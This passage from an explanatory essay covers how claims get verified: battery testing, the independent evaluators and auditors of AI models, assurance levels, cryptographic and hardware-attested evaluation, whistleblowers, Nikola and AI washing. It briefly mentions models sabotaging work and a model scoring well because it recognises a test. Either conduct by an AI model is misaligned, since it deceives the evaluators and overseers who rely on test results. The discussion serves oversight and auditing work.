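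| Works at 100°C | An earlier cell delivered its energy, but its pouch lost its vacuum | Whether it survives repeated use |
| Works at −30°C | VTT's temperature test did not cover it | Everything |
| Solid-state | The testing company Intertek found layers connected in series inside a newer cell | What the layers are made of |

The claim of 100,000 cycles could not have been fully tested by September, because even with five minutes to charge and five to discharge, that many cycles take nearly two years. A shorter test can still reveal rapid wear. The battery scientist Joachim Sann told heise's *Donut Battery* that the published data implied a loss of about 1 percent per cycle, so the cell would be worn out after 30 to 50 cycles. His estimate is for an early cell, and a few hundred cycles at VTT would show whether it is right.

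Donut Lab argues that Intertek's finding proves the battery is solid-state, because a liquid would leak between the layers and short-circuit them. This argument applies to the next generation of cells, not the one VTT measured. A chemical analysis would be more direct, but Electrek notes that VTT has not determined the chemistry and uses "solid-state" only in the project name, which the customer chose. The energy density can't establish that the battery is solid-state either, because the American company Amprius announced lithium-ion cells with 450 watt-hours per kilogram in 2022. VTT's test also couldn't show who had made the cell.

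Donut Lab and the makers of record solar cells both pay for their tests. But solar test centres follow a standard procedure, while Donut Lab decided what VTT would measure, in what order, and which reports to publish.

### Who tests AI models

Several organisations measure AI models from many developers, although AI has no equivalent of the solar tables. The UK AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI, which is part of NIST, concentrate on abilities that could threaten national security. METR, a non-profit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Epoch AI runs mathematics and other benchmarks, and the company Artificial Analysis compares models' scores, speed and price.

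| Tester | Access to models | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Often before release, under voluntary agreements | British taxpayers | The institute, which withholds some results for security or commercial reasons |
| CAISI | Before release under voluntary agreements, or by downloading open models | American taxpayers | The US government, within the terms of its agreements |
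| METR | Public services, and sometimes early access with extra information | Donors, while developers provide some free access | METR, though a confidentiality agreement can give the developer a say |
| Epoch AI | Mostly public services | Mostly donors, plus commissioned work | Epoch AI, within the terms of its contracts |
| Artificial Analysis | Mostly public services, sometimes before release | Subscribers and companies that commission private tests, including AI companies | Artificial Analysis for its public rankings, clients for private tests |

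None of these arrangements is fully independent. METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, but it disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because METR had seen confidential information. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI delayed disclosure of who had paid for FrontierMath. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry, and in September 2025 it published an unfavourable comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. The comparison may still be right, and other laboratories could repeat the tests because DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download.

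The more a tester depends on the developer's goodwill, the more the developer can influence what the public learns. A tester that buys access like any other customer can publish without permission, but it sees only the finished product. Early access lets a tester see more and lets the developer fix dangerous faults before release. But the developer can withdraw early access, since the agreements with both government institutes are voluntary.

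No tester of closed AI models has the position that NIST has in face recognition, because the tests run on the developer's computers. The developer could therefore favour a known tester's account, as Nate allegedly favoured investors. To guard against this, the founders of Artificial Analysis say they also run tests from accounts that don't identify their company.

### Why AI scores are harder to certify

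Laboratories in Colorado and Freiburg both measure power in watts and can trace their instruments to a common standard, but AI testers have to invent their units. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index and replaces the easy ones from time to time. When it did so in January 2026, the scores of leading models fell from as high as 73 to 50 or below, although the models had not changed.

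METR's unit, the time horizon, is easier to interpret. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the results:

P(success on a task that takes people time t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but the results were consistent with anything from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. The figure also depends on which tasks METR chose and which people it timed, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do half of all two-hour jobs.

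AI products also change faster than testers can measure them. A certified solar cell remains the same object during its years in the record tables, whereas an AI test report covers one version of a model with particular settings, and the developer may release another version within weeks. Testers with early access sometimes test a different version from the one the public gets. A report is therefore more useful if the tester states whether any of the tests were repeated after release.

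The biggest difference is that AI scores depend on how hard the tester tries. To score well, a model needs suitable instructions, software that lets it use tools, and enough time to work. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that changing only the software around the model could change GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming faults, by up to 11 percent, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent.

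The token budget also affects a test's results. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a study of seven models attacking simulated computer networks, including a corporate network that took 32 steps to break into completely. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. This took more money but no extra skill from the person running the attack. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

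A low score, like a failed replication, may show only that the tester gave up too early. Developers know their own models best and have the largest budgets, so their published scores can be higher than an outsider's even if no one cheated.

In Dunbar's study of perovskite cells, laboratories disagreed mainly because they had used different methods, which suggests a partial remedy. AI testers could run every model with the same software and budget to make the scores comparable. They could then run each model again with its developer's recommended setup and a much larger budget, and publish a curve of score against budget. The first result is better for choosing between products, and the second for judging how dangerous a model might be. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the tester has not found the model's limit.

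## Audits with access to confidential evidence

Outsiders can't check some claims for themselves, because the evidence is a trade secret or would help criminals. Suppose an AI developer says that before releasing a new model, it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, and that its managers acted on the results. The test questions may be dangerous to publish, and the minutes of the release meeting may describe future products. An audit lets an independent examiner see the confidential records under a duty of secrecy and publish only a conclusion.

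### How an audit works

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit procedure for leading AI developers that borrows from finance, aviation and computer security. The auditor and the company first agree in writing which claims, systems and risks the audit will cover and which it will leave out. A company can easily get a flattering result by keeping the scope narrow. For example, an audit of a public chatbot can be accurate and still miss a more dangerous model that only the company's staff use.

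To check the claim about weapons testing, the auditor would then need access to the model with and without its safety filters, the original test logs, the records of the release decision and the staff involved, for interviews. The company can protect its secrets by having her work on its premises or on a monitored computer. If the company refuses her something without a good reason, she should count the refusal against it.

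The auditor then gathers her own evidence by choosing which tests to rerun, comparing the results with the company's, and checking that the model she examined is the one customers get. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) suggests why raw records matter. In its experiment, six AI agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and filed a report, and a separate AI model had to find the step where a fault had entered. When no agent had named the right step, the auditing model found it 4.1 percent of the time from the reports, but 60.3 percent from the original documents. Guessing at random among the five possible steps would have been right 20 percent of the time.

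Deleting the line in which each agent named the step it suspected raised accuracy from 4.1 to 45.2 percent when the agent was wrong, but lowered it from 70.5 to 55.7 percent when the agent was right. These figures come from AI auditors, and human auditors may be less suggestible. Still, a sensible auditor would examine the raw records before reading the company's explanation of them.

Before the auditor finishes her report, the company can correct factual errors in the draft, and she records its objections. The report gives the audit's scope, her conclusion, her reservations and how confident she is. The board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary with her statement that the summary is fair.

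The report also lists the conditions under which its conclusion lapses. The conclusion of an AI audit might apply only to a particular model version, set of safety filters and way of offering the model to customers. If the company lets the model control a web browser, the conclusion lapses until the auditor has reviewed the change. Without such conditions, a company could keep advertising an audit of a product it had since altered.

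### Boeing's certifiers and Enron's accountants

Two well-known failures show how an examiner can lose independence. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets aircraft makers do much of its certification work. Some Boeing employees approve designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays and manages them. By the time of the 737 MAX, according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the new aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

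In an internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* dates the survey to 2016, the year before the aircraft entered service. The survey doesn't prove that any particular approval was wrong, but the committee found that representatives several times failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to the aviation news site AirInsight. In a letter, the House Transportation Committee (2020) concluded that problems with the delegation system "played key contributing roles" in the crashes.

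An examiner with an official title isn't independent if the company controls her pay, promotion and deadlines. Moving the work to government staff would not have fully solved the problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". An auditor needs enough expertise to reach an unwelcome finding and managers who will support it.

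In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its outside auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after it emerged that the company had hidden large debts in partnerships. Andersen had audited arrangements that it helped design, and a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk.

The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit. Such a ban removes the larger part of the $52 million Enron paid Andersen, but not the $25 million audit fee. Another common safeguard treats a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees. This would not have flagged Enron as a threat, because its $52 million was little more than half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion.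 But Enron was a huge client for the Houston partners who handled the account. A rule for AI auditors should therefore cover how much the people who sign the report depend on the client, as well as how much their firm does.

### Four levels of assurance

A short audit that relies on the company's word can find mistakes but is unlikely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state which of four AI Assurance Levels applies, so readers know how much to rely on it.

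| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can largely rule out | What she could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring safety failures in one system | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out | Feasible |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Negligence, chosen results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas she samples | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
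| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new tricks, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

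At level 1, the auditor tests a system through a connection like a customer's, with some extra settings and documents, and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor also sees detailed records, interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the company's own tests. At level 3, the auditor can examine any model, document or decision, and must be paid by someone other than the company. The standard for level 4 comes from arms control, and auditors assume that a rich and determined organisation is trying to cheat. A level 4 audit would involve several separate teams, surprise inspections and hardware that signs records of what it runs. It has been proposed as a way to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

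Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They said level 4 was not yet feasible, and their dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Their cost figures are also rough estimates. Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they also acknowledge that the audits available at the time could not detect deliberate deception by a company.

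### Knowing that nothing was left out

An auditor can examine everything a company provides and still not know whether it withheld anything. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and it is the biggest technical obstacle to the higher levels.

Random sampling can reveal problems only in the records on the auditor's list. If a company has falsified 5 percent of its test records, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But if the company trained a dangerous model and left it off the list, sampling won't find it, however many records she checks.

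An auditor could look for a secret training run by accounting for computing power, since training a large model needs a lot of it. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 chip-hours equal about 417 chips running all month. The gap may only be idle time or faulty logging, but it limits how large a secret training run could have been. The method works only if the auditor knows about all the chips. It also can't detect small acts with large consequences, such as switching off a safety filter or carrying a model out of the building on a USB stick. For those, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to employees who reveal what the company has hidden.

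Tamper-proof records don't guarantee completeness either. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a verification company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the file. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital fingerprint of such a file is genuine and prevents anyone from secretly altering the recorded content, but it covers only the beginning of the file. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record should state whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what was excluded. This helps with honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could lie about its coverage.

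An audit also misses changes made after it ends. Some US regulators station inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants and the largest banks, and an auditor could work inside an AI developer in the same way. A resident auditor would notice more than a yearly visitor, but might find it harder to report the staff the longer they worked together.

### Cost, capture and box-checking

Cost is the most obvious objection. A million dollars is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but an audit also takes scarce experts' time and may delay a release. If only careful companies pay for audits, they put themselves at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies should pay for high assurance only where a mistake would be very serious, that wide adoption would spread the burden, and that automation could make audits cheaper.

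Automation has a limit of its own, because an AI auditor may share weaknesses with the AI it examines. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from reliability engineering, the chance that a fault escapes k such auditors is:

P(fault escapes) = γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Here γ is the chance that a fault falls in a blind spot all the auditors share, and q is the chance that any one auditor misses a fault outside it. If γ is 20 percent and q is 30 percent, a fault escapes one auditor 44 percent of the time and five auditors just over 20 percent of the time. Adding a hundred more of the same auditors would hardly help, but a person or an unrelated model might not have that blind spot.

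Capture means an auditor comes to serve the company instead of the public. The proposal would limit auditors' financial ties, require a gap between working for a developer and auditing it, and have a public body inspect the auditors. To reduce capture of that body, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Brundage and colleagues also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment schemes in which developers don't pay their auditors directly. These are good safeguards, but few people have the necessary expertise, and many of those own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company she audits but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. A sceptic could reasonably reject this compromise.

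Companies may treat audits as box-checking, satisfying the checklist without becoming safer. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that standards fix the goals and let methods change, that auditors attack a system instead of only reading its paperwork, and that inspectors sometimes repeat an audit to see if they reach the same result. Financial auditing gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough. The United States created an inspector of auditors after Enron, and its inspections have repeatedly found the same box-checking. The inspector may have prevented worse, but an inspector alone doesn't solve the problem.

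An audit also needs a definite promise to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Many policies hedged their commitments with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", so no auditor could find that a company had broken them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and some may do more in practice.

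The law has so far relied more on published policies than on full audits. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further by calling for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. British government guidance issued in 2026 for public-sector AI projects recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but Ghanem and Al-Bander object that it doesn't specify how independent they should be.

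Pilot audits have been modest. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open model gpt-oss. Both reviews gave outsiders more to rely on than the company's own claims, but neither was designed to detect deliberate deception by the company.

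### Checks that reveal only the answer

An audit requires the company to trust the auditor with its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the company convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Arms inspectors have an especially difficult version of this problem because they need to confirm that an object a country plans to destroy is a real nuclear warhead, but the country can't let them see the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* in which the inspector fires neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors. Neutrons passing through the detectors leave small bubbles that can be counted later. The counts alone would form a picture of the warhead, so the country secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand to cancel the picture.

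Suppose an unobstructed detector would gain 1,000 bubbles, and a detector behind a certain part of a genuine warhead would gain only 300. The owner preloads the second detector with 700. If the object is genuine, every detector ends with about 1,000 bubbles and the inspector sees a blank picture. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to add 400 bubbles at that spot, the total is 1,100. Chance typically moves the count by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a difference of 100 stands out.

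The owner might cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also measures a reference warhead, such as one she picked from a deployed missile, and decides at random which set of detectors to use for which object. If the owner has prepared one set for a fake, the inspector has an even chance of putting it behind the genuine reference, where the picture won't be blank. An owner who tried this with ten fakes would escape detection about once in 1,000 attempts.

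In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed that the method could distinguish different arrangements of metal cubes. The method confirms that an object matches the reference, but not that the country has declared all its warheads.

An AI developer could use cryptography to prove a test score while keeping its model secret. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. After running the test, it produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint earned the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

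The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute the proof. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The pass takes well under a second. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 short answers would take more than ten days. Leading models are many times larger and may generate thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Proofs have been getting faster, and a company could use many processors at once, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still considered such proofs too inefficient for practical use at scale.

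Testing on protected hardware takes much less computation. The developer and the tester first agree on a small program to run the test. The developer sends its encrypted model to a processor that can attest to the program it is running, and the tester sends encrypted questions. The processor decrypts both inside a protected area, runs the test and releases only the score. The tester never sees the model, and the developer can't train on the questions because it never sees them. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of protection on Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent.

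Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an evaluation on H100 chips with PySyft, a software framework from the non-profit OpenMined, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Security is the larger worry. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI developer has when it tests its model in its own data centre. Housing the machine with a third party would reduce this risk.

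Neither method improves the test itself. If a model had memorised the questions, or behaved well because it recognised the test, its score would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found something that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer, post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI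 firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026).

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

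On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were the discoveries the US government had referred to. They withheld their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

An outsider can reasonably conclude that at least one real weakness exists. AI companies benefit from seeming to have powerful models, but the NSA and the NCSC employ expert cryptographers and would be embarrassed if they endorsed a mistake. The claim was also plausible beforehand, because in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

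The confirmations are less independent than they look, though. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear from the report of his remarks whether British experts had repeated the mathematics. The companies had also consulted the US government about what to disclose. All the public statements might therefore rest on one or two examinations.

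It is much harder to judge how serious the weaknesses are. Governments were already urging a move to post-quantum encryption because of quantum computers, so the same advice would make sense even if the new discoveries were minor. The companies' own plans are better evidence, because moving their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now is expensive and suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. But outsiders can't verify that there is no immediate threat, and both the companies and the agencies had a reason to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

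The announcement is also weak evidence about what AI can do unaided. The statement credits "researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI", without specifying how much of the work their models did, how many attempts failed or what the successful ones cost. The two companies' discoveries support each other only if both found the same weakness, which the statement doesn't make clear.

The companies could prove more without publishing their methods. If an attack recovers secret keys, an outsider could create a new key and challenge the company to break it. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes a similar point about the July attacks on HAWK and AES. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code against a weakened version and see it recover keys. The AES result only made an attack somewhat faster, so confirming it took a formal proof and experts to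 check that it proved the right thing.

In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh introduced zkPi, which lets someone show that they have a valid Lean proof without revealing it. It handled 57.9 percent of the theorems in one of Lean's core libraries and 14.1 percent in a larger one, within four and a half minutes per theorem. However, the theorem itself has to be public. Publishing it, like a key-breaking challenge, would reveal which algorithm was weak, and the companies have avoided naming any. They could have published a fingerprint of their findings without revealing the algorithm, but their statement doesn't include one.

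The discovery also matters for auditing because attested hardware and tamper-proof logs rely on digital signatures, which a company could forge if the signature algorithm had a weakness. Outsiders don't know whether the new weaknesses affect signatures, but anyone building an audit system in 2026 has good reason to use post-quantum signatures.

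## Insiders, short sellers and courts

People other than auditors expose most false claims, even though auditors are supposed to catch them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed each one. They started from shareholder lawsuits and left out those that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. Then they read about 800 news articles per case.

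In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
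| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| The SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% | 7.6% |

The figure for short sellers is the least certain. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Short sellers openly exposed only five of the frauds. Dyck and colleagues credited them with 17 more because bets against the company had risen sharply in the three months before the news. Some of those investors may only have heard rumours. The figure for employees may be too low, since a journalist's scoop can begin with a secret tip from an employee.

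Employees learn about fraud through their work, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. Among the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Rewards seem to encourage reporting. A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers, and many such cases concern healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. Auditors have an incentive to stay silent, since half of the 16 who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with a normal turnover of about 5 percent a year.

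### The frauds nobody found

A study of exposed frauds can't show how many stayed hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated this from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Its other clients suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched them for the next scandal. The study looked at frauds that had begun before the collapse and compared how many came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies:

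share normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

If fraud came to light at 1 in 100 other companies and 3 in 100 former Andersen clients, the share would be one third. The study's best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. That estimate implies that about 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

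The formula assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence against the first assumption, but they could not rule out a difference. If Andersen's clients were one and a half times as likely to commit fraud, the detected share would be 50 percent instead of 33. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of their frauds, it would be about 26 percent. The frauds counted are also only alleged, because the cases settled before a court could decide whether anyone had meant to deceive. Both studies cover large listed companies, so the figures are only a rough guide to start-ups with exaggerated demonstrations.

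### Nikola's truck on the hill

In December 2016 Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola, unveiled the Nikola One and told the audience, "this thing fully functions and works." In January 2018 the company posted a video titled "Nikola One in Motion". The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the truck, which appeared to be driving under its own power on a level road, was rolling down a hill. According to the indictment, quoted in FreightWaves' *The case against Nikola’s Trevor Milton*, the crew had removed the batteries and the turbine for safety, taped the door to keep it from falling off, and towed the truck up the hill three times.

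Nikola was a private company then, so nobody could bet against its shares on the stock market. The shares began trading in June 2020. On 10 September, two days after Nikola announced a partnership with General Motors, the short-selling firm Hindenburg Research published *Nikola*, a long report accusing the company of fraud. Hindenburg disclosed in the report that it had bet against the shares. The report included text messages from a former employee, who said Nikola's chief engineer had described how the company towed the truck up a hill and let it roll.

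The employee's story was hearsay on its own, so Hindenburg looked for the road. It found a straight two-mile stretch in Utah with a steady 3 percent slope. An investigator parked an SUV at the top, put it in neutral and rolled for about 2.1 miles, reaching 56 miles an hour. The test showed that the employee's story was physically possible, and anyone could repeat it, but it didn't prove that Nikola's truck lacked an engine.

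Another insider, Paul Lackey, an engineer who had done contract work for Nikola, gave Hindenburg information in return for a share of its profits. Bloomberg News' *Nikola Whistleblower Made $600,000 Off Short Sale, Jury Told* reports that he admitted this under questioning by Milton's lawyers. The payment was a good reason to check his claims, but it did not affect physical evidence such as the slope of the road.

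Nikola replied that it had described the truck only as "In Motion" in the video's title, and had never described it as "under its own propulsion" or "powertrain driven". It added that a third party had filmed the truck for a commercial, and that people who invested in Nikola at the time knew what the truck could do. It also argued that the Nikola One was not a "pusher", the industry's word for a show vehicle that can't drive, because Nikola had designed it to drive. But it conceded that it had decided not to finish the work needed to make it drive.

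The video's title was literally true, but Nikola also made claims that could not be true of a truck without a working powertrain. Hindenburg Research's *We View Nikola’s Response As a Tacit Admission of Securities Fraud* points out that the video's description called the vehicle "the 1,000 HP, zero-emission Nikola One semi-truck". On Facebook, the company told a commenter that the truck could handle a "7% grade, no problem".

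Nikola was right that it had better trucks by 2020. It had been demonstrating self-propelled prototypes of a later model since April 2019, and said one had run on hydrogen while delivering beer on public roads. It later sold both battery and hydrogen trucks, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the video that Nikola would never build a working truck.

The legal case took much longer than the exposure. In December 2021 Nikola agreed to pay $125 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021) lists misleading claims, including some about hydrogen production, truck orders and refuelling times. A jury convicted Milton of securities fraud and wire fraud in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023. NBC Philadelphia reports that he remained free while he appealed,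 and that Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025, two weeks after prosecutors had asked the judge to make him repay shareholders $680 million. Axios' *Trevor Milton, convicted Nikola founder and Utah entrepreneur, pardoned by Trump* (2025) reports that he would no longer have to pay. That August, Milton cited the pardon to defend his claim of nearly $70 million, mostly for legal costs, against the bankrupt Nikola. He argued that Trump had deemed him "factually innocent" (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nikola CEO Says Trump Pardon Protects $70 Million Claim* (2025)), but the pardon has no bearing on whether the truck could drive.

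### How Theranos employees raised the alarm

Theranos was a private company too, so no short seller had a reason to investigate its blood tests. Its employees reported the problems instead. In March 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather sat on the board, wrote to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name. To show that their results are accurate, laboratories have to test samples sent by an outside organization the same way they test patients' blood. Shultz said Theranos used commercial machines for these samples while testing some patients' blood on its own device. An official replied that this would break the rules, but the public did not find out for another year and a half.

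Shultz also complained to Elizabeth Holmes and resigned after her deputy dismissed his concerns. He later spoke to the journalist John Carreyrou, and so did his former colleague Erika Cheung and Adam Rosendorff, who had run the laboratory. When the company's lawyers pursued Shultz, his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories, and inspectors arrived that month. In January 2016 the agency announced that problems at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The inspectors could demand records that Carreyrou could not, but patients and investors learned about the problem from his articles before the agency finished its work. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients.

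### AI washing

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for overstating how much a product uses AI or what the AI can do. The United States has no specific law against it, so regulators there rely on older laws against fraud and false advertising.

In a typical securities fraud case, the SEC has to show that someone made a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, and did so knowingly or recklessly. For some charges, including many against investment advisers, carelessness is enough. The FTC, which protects consumers, has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision, but it doesn't have to prove intent. Criminal prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

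| Company | What it claimed | What the regulator alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not used the data in this way | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment, order final in early 2025 |
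| Presto, a restaurant technology company | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help, and early units ran another company's software | No fine, January 2025 |

The companies in the table settled, so no court tested the allegations. The SEC said it chose not to fine Presto partly because the company was short of money and had cooperated. The other payments were far smaller than Nikola's. They could hurt a small company, but a large one might treat them as an advertising cost.

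Enforcement continued after the change of government in January 2025. In February the SEC set up a unit whose work includes fraud involving AI, and in April prosecutors brought the criminal case against Nate's founder. In August the FTC sued Air AI, which had claimed in its advertising that its software could replace human sales staff. The FTC withdrew an order against the writing tool Rytr in December, but that case was about people using the tool to write fake reviews, not about exaggerated claims of what it could do.

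Courts had decided little about such claims by June 2026. The Nate case was still heading for trial, and no jury had yet had to decide how much human help makes a claim of automation false. Nate allegedly automated almost nothing, so a conviction would not settle that question for companies that automated more, such as one that automated 80 percent of its orders but claimed 95 percent.

Investors can also sue, but they must prove that they relied on the false statement, directly or through the market price, and that it caused their losses. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Apple's shareholders sued in June 2025 over new features for its voice assistant, Siri, which Apple had shown a year earlier and then postponed. They alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it announced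 the features. If such a case gets past the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test results, as happened with Tesla's 2016 video, but many cases settle before the public sees this evidence.

### Protection for AI company staff

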